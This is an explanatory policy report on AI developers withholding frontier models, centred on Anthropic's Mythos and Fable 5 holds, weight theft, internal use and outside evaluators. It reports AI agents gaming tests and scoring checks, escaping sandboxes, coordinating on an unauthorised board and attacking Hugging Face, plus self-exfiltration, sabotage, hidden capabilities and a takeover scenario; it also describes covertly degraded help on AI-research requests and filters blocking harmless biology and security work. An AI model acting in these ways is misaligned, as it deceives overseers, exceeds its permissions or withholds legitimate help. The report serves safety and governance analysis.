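These are the best figures for the eve of Fable 5's release. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a note from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, gives the same totals for reports and fixes as of 7 June. By then maintainers had fixed about 6 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Even if they made all 97 fixes after the April announcement, they averaged only about two a day. At that rate, clearing the reports they already had would have taken almost two more years.

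Anthropic expected the rate to improve and said it was probably missing some fixes. But human work limited the pace, because someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write to the maintainers, who then need about two weeks on average to fix a serious one. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By convention, software makers get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so a maintainer who received a report on the day of the announcement had until 6 July, four weeks after Fable 5 came out.

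Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That model was on general release, so these repairs did not depend on withholding a model.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project good publicity, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check.

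An outside audit in September supports part of this complaint. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's published records and found 202 fixes in one and 421 in another, out of 26,153 findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. The maintainers' ratings suggest that the backlog is less dangerous than it looks from the headline numbers, and many of the findings are unchecked candidates. Even by the larger count, most of the repair work remained three months after the hold ended.

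Fable 5 has filters meant to stop customers from exploiting these unrepaired flaws, so its release did not make them all easy to exploit. The flaws become much more dangerous if someone breaks the filters or if another developer releases a similar model without them.

### How the safeguards held up

The government ordered the withdrawal three days after the launch. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and two from other companies, could identify the same flaws that the Amazon researchers had found with Fable 5. It concluded that the researchers' technique had got past the filters only for requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

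By 30 June, 21 days after release, nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three of those days, which weakens this evidence, though expert testers kept working on it during the withdrawal.

The filters also caught many harmless requests. Before the launch, Anthropic put the share of sessions with any rerouting below 5 percent, but biologists would have seen much more of it, since almost every biology question went to the weaker model. In cybersecurity, Anthropic did not want the filters to interfere with ordinary debugging or log analysis, but it acknowledged blocking a large fraction of low-risk security work to be safe. The new classifier introduced to fix the reported bypass flagged even more routine coding requests.

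Improving the biology filter took another 59 days after launch, almost as long as the wait between the April announcement and the release. Engineers rewrote the filter's rules, consulted experts and retrained it, and in Anthropic's tests it rerouted about 85 percent fewer biology requests. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms. The filter still rerouted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

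Anthropic had to reverse another safeguard within two days. It had designed Fable 5 at launch to give less effective help with requests about building frontier AI models, without telling the user. Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company apologised after an outcry and made the restriction visible.

For most customers, an over-strict Fable 5 was still better than no Fable 5. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to a model that falls back to Opus in 5 percent of cases was using Opus all the time.

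### Did the hold work?

The hold achieved what Anthropic said it wanted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* notes that the company released a public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient. By then the Glasswing launch partners had used the model for at least 63 days, and many for several weeks longer. In April, thezvi had predicted "chaos" in *Claude Mythos* if anyone with a credit card could use the model to attack every major operating system and browser. Willison accepted the restriction as a reasonable trade-off for giving trusted teams extra time.

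Nobody can say how many attacks the hold prevented, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model in April. The repairs at Mozilla and OpenBSD are real, but some would have happened anyway with other models. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that Mythos did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training, partly because holding it back widened the gap between what the company and the public could use. The post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Anthropic also rated the catastrophic risk as low, so the disagreement is mostly about whether lesser harms can justify a delay.

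The lesser harms could be very large. Anthropic cites a rough estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year. If a model released without safeguards had raised that by a fifth, it would have added $100 billion a year in damage, the level at which Karnofsky would consider costly preparation worthwhile. A 63-day delay seems a modest precaution against such a rise, even if the rise was unlikely.

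The case is weaker evidence that developers can skip advance work. Anthropic described Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones, and it released Fable 5 about seventeen months after first publishing research on those, in January 2025. A developer that needed the same seventeen months, but started only when Mythos Preview was ready for internal use, would have finished in July 2027. A newcomer might need much less time, because the early research concentrated on chemical and biological weapons and Anthropic's published work would be available to learn from. Still, the 63 days measure only how long Anthropic had to wait after all that preparation, so they are a poor guide to how long the whole job takes.

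The last stage is also hard to judge from outside. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later. The extra staff may have made rapid progress, and the decision to reroute requests so broadly must have helped. But without a measurable standard, outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from better filters and how much from a willingness to block more harmless requests.

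Anthropic was also in a favourable position, because it had a weaker model on which to test its filters and enough staff to double the team. The danger it faced was misuse by customers, so the case doesn't show how a hold would work against stolen weights or a model that deceives its own engineers.

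## Theft of model weights before release

While Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a thief could have tried to copy the model's weights. The filters Anthropic was building during that time would not have prevented the theft or limited what the stolen copy could do.

### Why a hold does not cover theft

Weights can be stolen before a model is finished, because developers save copies throughout training so that they can go back if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, engineers saw Mythos Preview gaming its training tasks, discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved copy. An early copy is less capable than the final model but may be easier to misuse. Versions of Mythos Preview without safeguards existed alongside the standard one during training, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers'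 Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), and a thief who took one of those would have no refusal training to remove.

A developer can end the danger from customers' use of a model by withdrawing it, and the danger from its own staff's use by stopping that use. METR points out that neither step removes the risk of theft, which lasts as long as the company has the weights without strong security.

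Thieves can steal a model's weights before or after its release, so delay doesn't create this risk. Delaney and colleagues think an unreleased model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. One likely reason is that serving the public puts copies on many more machines. Delaying release may therefore slightly lower the monthly risk of theft. But Delaney and colleagues also expect unreleased models to attract more thieves as the gap between internal and public models widens.

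A theft while the model is being held back also does more damage to the developer's plan. The thief gets the model without filters, including the capability that the developer was keeping from attackers, so one theft can defeat the purpose of the delay.

A partial hold is also vulnerable to theft. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, anyone who stole the weights of the public model would also have the restricted one.

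Encrypting the weights and keeping them offline until the safeguards are ready would probably make theft much harder, but it would also defeat most of the purpose of the delay. Engineers need a running model to fit classifiers to it and test those classifiers with attacks, and partners need one to find flaws in their software.

### How weights can get out

Outsiders can break into the company's network or the data centres it uses. Defenders have to protect many parts at once. Some chips keep a model's weights in a sealed area while the model runs, but *AI Security Priorities* warns that even the most advanced of these systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

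Insiders already have some of the access that an outsider has to win. Delaney and colleagues include contractors as well as employees in this group, and consider that they might work with foreign governments or criminal organisations. (An insider can also misuse the running model without copying it, which is a separate problem.)

Suppliers also add to the risk of theft. A developer may rent computing power from several companies and buy training data from others, and a weakness at any of them can give an attacker a way in.

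The model itself might also copy its weights to a computer outside the company. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists this "self-exfiltration" among eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argues it would probably catch and limit such an attempt. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the overall risk from current models is low but is not convinced that the company can reliably stop future models from escaping. Self-exfiltration is harder to prevent with models that automate AI research, because they need broad access to the company's code and training systems.

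Some security measures work against several of these routes. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to the weights, so an insider cannot act alone. It also limits how much data can leave its systems in a given time. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes a second, a hacker, an employee or the model itself would need more than two days to copy them out, and the security team would have that long to notice. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, counts ten such controls, but Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them, so outsiders cannot tell how well those six work.

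### How strong the defences are

RAND's five security levels rank defences by the attackers they should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

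Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading AI companies broadly at SL3. Anthropic uses its own scale, and describes the security half of its current standard, ASL-3, as protection against attackers other than states. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies as covered. It leaves out sophisticated insiders and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers.

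Other companies' plans are less specific. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows companies' safety promises, reports that Google DeepMind recommends SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's abilities, with SL4 for models that do AI research almost without humans. The blogger thought OpenAI's plans sounded like SL2 or slightly better. Both are judgements about plans for future models, and a company's actual defences may be better or worse.

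AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes an earlier, more ambitious version of Anthropic's policy, which promised protection against theft by states before AI dramatically sped up AI progress. The blogger compared this to SL5 and doubted that the company was on track. The 2026 version keeps ASL-3 for Anthropic's own models, and thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that it names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry.

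If these descriptions are right, delaying a model's release in 2026 may keep it from most criminals but not from a capable state that badly wants it. That may be enough for a model that is dangerous mainly in criminals' hands, provided that no state passes a stolen copy on, but it isn't enough for a model that could give a hostile government a military advantage.

A developer can improve its security while holding back a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In early April, about six weeks after staff began using the model, Anthropic started a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its protections, and that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights, made internal services verify each other's identity,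 and retired old infrastructure. Most teams met their targets by early summer, around the time Fable 5 came out.

ASL-3 had been in force for almost a year when the hold began. Still, for most of the hold Anthropic guarded Mythos Preview with defences it considered inadequate. The delay gave it time to improve them but could not protect the weights in the meantime. Nolan reports that in November the company delayed training its next model, partly to tighten weight security first.

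### What thieves are known to have taken

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) said they knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. They also cited research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. Security varies between companies, and some have made no public commitments about it.

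The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may never notice, and a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Intruders have reached other valuable material. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology.

In April 2026 outsiders gained access to a model that was on hold. ai.rud.is reports that contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. Attack Surface AI, describing what is probably the same incident, reports that the unauthorised users gained access on the day Anthropic announced the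 model's limited release.

Nobody got the weights. The contractors could only send requests to a model running on systems Anthropic controlled, so the company could shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of their access, which it could not have done with a stolen copy. But the incident shows that a hold on release can fail through a supplier even when the weights stay safe.

### How the risk adds up

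Suppose that thieves have a chance $q$ of stealing the weights in any month when security is inadequate, and that every month is independent of the others. Over $m$ such months, the chance of at least one theft is

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

If weights without adequate security had a 1 percent chance of being stolen each month, a figure invented for illustration, the risk of theft would be 7.7 percent over 8 months and 2.0 percent over 2 months.

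| Monthly chance of theft | 2 months without adequate security | 8 months without adequate security |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 33.7% |

The months in this calculation run from when the first valuable weights exist until security is adequate. If the security work takes 8 months, a developer that starts it when the weights appear faces the full 7.7 percent risk, whether it releases the model immediately or holds it for a year. Starting 6 months earlier reduces the risk to 2.0 percent.

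Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can say which row of the table is closest to the truth, and even they may not know. The lack of confirmed thefts doesn't settle the question. If five companies each guarded valuable weights for three years (180 company-months), and each faced a 1 percent risk of theft per month, there would still be about a one in six chance of no thefts. It is also doubtful that companies would detect and disclose every theft. Governments may know more, as Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers lack governments' access to classified information about threats.

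The monthly chance of theft also changes over time, so even a good estimate would soon be out of date. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects protection to get harder as it adds computing power from providers with uneven security and as models improve faster than defences. The chance in one month also depends on what happened in earlier months, because an intruder may stay in a network unnoticed for a long time.

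### Copying a model through its answers

Delaying release does protect a model against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the first model's answers. The public cannot send requests to an unreleased model, so a rival has no answers to train on. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this kind of copying as a threat that researchers still need to measure and defend against. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* that Anthropic's September account of Claude misuse included distillation cases.

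Distillation is hard to stop once a model is on sale, because each request can look like ordinary use. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the rival collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and its model gets measurably better at high-risk work such as coding, hacking or biology. Anthropic's main defence is to hide the model's detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training a rival model. Customers see a summary of the reasoning instead, and a smaller model paraphrases many of the comments the main model makes between steps of a task.

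To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from real use. The paraphrasing and summaries clearly reduced those models' gains in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. The defences covered only Fable 5, and a bug weakened one of them for a few days after launch. Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. For now, a hold is probably more reliable protection, although it lasts only until release.

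Delaying release also depends on keeping outsiders from using the model. Collecting 10,000 transcripts over two weeks requires about 700 a day, which software could easily collect with a working API key like the one the contractors obtained in April. Partners in a limited release have legitimate access and could, in principle, do the same.

A rival that cannot query a model may try to steal it instead. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes off other ways of copying its models. Most would-be copiers could not break into a company with SL3 defences, so delaying release stops them for a while. A state with a capable hacking agency could still try to steal the weights, and if it succeeded it would have the whole model rather than an imitation.

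## Use of unreleased models inside the company

Even if nobody steals a model's weights, a hold leaves the model with one very active user: the company that built it.

### What the model does during a hold

Developers use their newest models largely to build more AI. Charnock and colleagues list the most sensitive jobs: research, engineering, generating training data, testing other models, safety work, and maintaining the systems that all of this runs on. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used the coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. Research probably didn't go four times as fast, because writing code faster doesn't shorten an experiment's wait for chips.

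A model doing this work needs wide access. According to Delaney and colleagues, internal models can often reach training systems, safety tests, security controls and the company's private code. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that companies may grant this access before anyone has assessed the model thoroughly, and may discover its capabilities only when staff use it in their daily work.

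The period of internal use varies. OpenAI used GPT-4 in-house for about six months before launching it, and probably used later models in-house for less time. Some models, such as Mythos Preview, never go on general release. What a model does in this period also matters more than it used to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI.

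### Why testing before release comes too late

METR argued in its January 2025 essay that testing a product just before release doesn't suit AI, because a company can endanger people who never use its model simply by keeping it or using it internally. Many industries test at that stage, checking cars for crash safety or toys for choking hazards, because the main danger is to the buyer. METR compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which researchers have to secure long before anyone puts them to use. It still considered testing before release necessary, since customers can cause harm too. But a test after months of internal use comes too late to prevent harm during those months.

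Employees can misuse a model that hasn't been released. Some work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, so they don't need a jailbreak. Delaney and colleagues worry that an insider could use an internal model for a large cyberattack or to develop a biological weapon. A company can limit who has access and log what they do, which is far easier with its own staff than with millions of customers. METR also argues that society probably doesn't want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use incredibly powerful AI. Access controls are little help if the people who set them are misusing the model.

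A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. While working inside the company, it might sabotage research or hide its abilities during tests. Later tests may not reveal this, because some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason testing the finished model isn't enough.

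Finally, an unreleased model can pass its flaws on to its successor. If a company uses the model to grade the successor's answers in training, and the model overrates answers that merely look right, the successor learns to produce such answers, even if nobody intended this. A model that did intend harm could also corrupt the training data, the tests or the training code. Delaney and colleagues warn that such changes could compound over time and be hard to detect. Even if the company never sold the first model, customers who bought its successor would still get the flaw.

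### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a model that OpenAI never meant to release caused serious harm outside the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept the models off the internet. The models escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass the test. An internal research model, comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the activity.

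The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated what the models had done and found that roughly 700 agents, copies of a model working on their own, had attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes that the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats. According to OpenAI, the real scoring system didn't include the check they were trying to satisfy, so the later break-ins gained them nothing.

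OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training, which had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

OpenAI already had safeguards that would have helped, but it had not extended all of them to internal tests. In a test it designed afterwards, models were over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Some difference between internal and public safeguards is hard to avoid, because a company can't measure how well a model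 hacks while a filter is blocking it. Monitoring doesn't interfere with tests in this way, and OpenAI now requires it when models this capable use tools in training or tests.

People also missed warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant these observations were.

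Apollo Research points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

The agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face, and Amodei considers the economic damage minimal. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that is more capable but no better aligned could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

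The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Before the July incident, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed unreleased models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't make them very hard to stop. METR expected such operations to become much harder to stop within months.

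### The argument against delaying only the release

Delaying only the public release of a model might make things worse if the danger begins inside the company. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes this argument about the danger of a misaligned AI taking over and the danger of a small group using AI to seize power.

1. A company uses a model internally to automate AI research, while the public has no access to it.
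2. That model builds a more capable successor and so helps to determine the successor's goals.
3. The company repeats this until it has a model that could take over the world once released.
4. If an untrustworthy model did the building, the final model is probably untrustworthy too, and stopping its release is unlikely to work. It may appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to stop it, or escape. Competition also pushes the company to release something so useful.
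5. People therefore need to intervene earlier, while the company is still using AI to build AI.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. The AI doesn't start killing people until 2030, long after anyone could have prevented it.

Delaying release widens the internal-public gap, the difference between the best model a company uses itself and the best it has released. The author thinks a wide gap concentrates power, because only the company has the most capable AI. It also leaves society less prepared, since people can't react to abilities they haven't seen, and keeps better models from outsiders who might use them for safety research or to help people coordinate. The author tentatively concludes that a company should not delay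 release unless it also slows development and internal use.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the second half of that recommendation matters. If a company's best model improves by $g$ points a month on some scale, and the public gets each model $d$ months after staff do, the gap is

$$G = g \times d.$$

If a company's models improve by 2 points a month, a three-month delay leaves the public's models 6 points behind the company's. If AI then doubles the pace of research, the same delay leaves them 12 points behind. The company can bring the gap back to 6 points by halving either the delay or the pace of research. Real progress is less steady, but a delay that seemed modest can still leave the public much further behind a year later.

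The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, especially with the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. For a time, the best defence against misuse might even be to keep the gap wide on purpose, so that defenders always have better AI than attackers. But the author worries that this strategy is expensive and takes discipline, and that society might be less prepared for a sudden improvement in the public version than for a gradual one.

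Release also helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research or train on its answers. This shortens the time until more dangerous models arrive and reduces the leader's advantage. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but guesses that the benefits still outweigh it. The author also concedes that delaying release might be a step towards delaying internal use, in which case delay could be worthwhile even if its direct effects are bad.

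The argument's weakest step is probably the inference that releasing models is valuable because internal use is dangerous. Releasing a model doesn't stop the company from using it to build the next one. Release helps only if outsiders notice problems and persuade the company or a government to act. The post therefore makes a stronger case for restricting internal use than for releasing models sooner, and one commenter drew the same conclusion.

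It is also uncertain how much a model shapes its successor's goals. OpenAI blames the Hugging Face incident on the rewards used in training, not on an earlier model, so the incident isn't evidence of such influence. The influence presumably grows as people check less of the model's work. If engineers still choose the training data and review the code, a bad model has fewer chances to affect the next one than if it does all the work itself.

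### Would limited release be enough?

A developer could try to get the benefits of release by giving the model to selected outsiders. The post's author guesses that this would lose most of those benefits, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the loss depends on the benefit. The Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview to find flaws without everyone else having it. A company could also give safety researchers early access, and it could tell the public what a model can do without letting them use it, as Anthropic did in April.

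Limited release does much less to reduce the concentration of power, because the developer chooses who gets access and can withdraw it. People with access also discover only the abilities that their own work brings out. The author thinks general release better reveals a model's true abilities because millions of customers try far more things.

Another reply is that a model confined to one company has less reach. It can't act through millions of customers' accounts, so it would have to be more capable to take over directly from inside the company. The author accepts this. But an internal model may have access to training systems and weights, often with fewer safeguards, and confinement can fail, as OpenAI's sandboxes show. An internal model can also influence its successor, which gains wider reach when the company releases it.

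### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders might instead monitor AI companies from within. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. This independent team would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

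Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

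OpenAI's programme is more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and the company announced the programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a particular task: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR, for example, looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reward-based training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

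Critics objected to the restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

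In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Under the publication terms he quotes, OpenAI may not ask Apollo Research to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence. Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently.

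Even with good access, an evaluator may be unable to publish its evidence. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR did publish a disagreement with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

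A company can also limit what evaluators investigate. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to a METR statement that beSpacific republished in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on one week in July, which OpenAI had defined as the incident, although agents had been getting onto the internet since May. In METR's assessment of the four companies, any participant could withdraw without the public knowing. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

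Embedded evaluators therefore deal with only part of the internal-public gap. They can tell outsiders about a dangerous unreleased model, but outsiders still can't use it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't affect the company's decisions.

### What the law requires and what developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, explicitly covers risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has almost the same text. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but doesn't state explicitly whether this applies to internal use. Its Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply, counts a developer's own use of a model as use.

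| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Publish and follow a plan that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Under the Code, assess models' ability to automate AI research, and guard against insiders and against models that copy themselves or sabotage work |
| Regular reporting | Submit summaries of internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Under the Code, tell the European AI Office how the company uses the model, including to develop other models |
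| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under the Code, report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Main weakness | No minimum standard for the plan | The Code applies only to companies that sign it |

Delaney and colleagues note that these rules leave developers considerable discretion about what to report. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises a different concern, that some legal duties apply only when a company releases a model. SB 53, for instance, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model. A company can put off that report by keeping the model in-house, although the duties about internal use still apply.

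Developers' public reporting on their internal models is patchy. Anthropic disclosed that staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, and OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face incident, but only after the models had caused the damage. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report more routinely on internal models. They suggest, for example, that a company disclose how long its models work without human direction and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

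Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Details about monitoring could help a malicious employee or a misaligned model avoid it, and news that a company is using far more of its computing power internally could push rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend sending regulators a confidential section on insider threats. Sharing details with outsiders can also help developers find security flaws. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

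## Rival and open-weight models with similar capability

A developer can restrict what its own staff do with a model, but it can't control when another company releases an equally capable one. Once that happens, continuing to delay release protects people only from attackers who can't get the same help elsewhere.

### What a rival's release changes

How much a rival's model undermines the delay depends mostly on the rival's safeguards. If the model has good misuse filters, most attackers gain little from it and the delay keeps most of its value. If the filters are weak, attackers will switch to the rival's model. The delay becomes useful again if the rival repairs its filters, bans accounts or withdraws the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

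The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that after an open-weight release, users can remove the model's safeguards, pass on copies and run it on private systems that nobody monitors. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers of open-weight models therefore have to think through, before release, how attackers might use them.

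Suppose a hold lasts $H$ days, a rival releases a similar model after $R$ days, and a share $s$ of would-be attackers can get what they need from it. If $R$ is less than $H$, the hold is worth

$$R + (1-s)(H-R)$$

days of full protection. The table applies this to a 60-day hold with a rival release on day 20. The shares are invented.

| What the rival releases | Share of attackers who can use it | Days of full protection | Can the rival undo it? |
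|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model with good filters | 10% | 56 | Yes |
| Closed model with weak filters | 60% | 36 | Yes |
| Open-weight model | 100% | 20 | No |

### How soon another company matched Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A week later, AISI published results showing that the two models performed similarly.

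One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 and did better than Mythos on a range of shorter exercises. With only ten runs each, the one-run difference on The Last Ones is very weak evidence that Mythos is better at that test.

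A comparable model therefore went on general release 16 days into a 63-day hold. Anthropic knew more about its model than anyone outside the company, yet even its lowest estimate of $R$ was more than ten times the actual value. A developer that plans its safeguards around a guess at $R$ could easily overestimate it too.

The hold was still useful despite GPT-5.5, because OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version and gave less guarded versions only to vetted defenders. The 63-day hold was equivalent to about 58 days of full protection if a tenth of would-be attackers could get past those guardrails, and just under 40 days if half could. Nobody has published a figure for the actual share.

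Mythos Preview also improved while it was on hold. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. A rival can therefore match the version a developer has announced and still be behind the version the developer is using. But this lead matters little to defenders, who now have to cope with attackers that may be as skilled as the April version.

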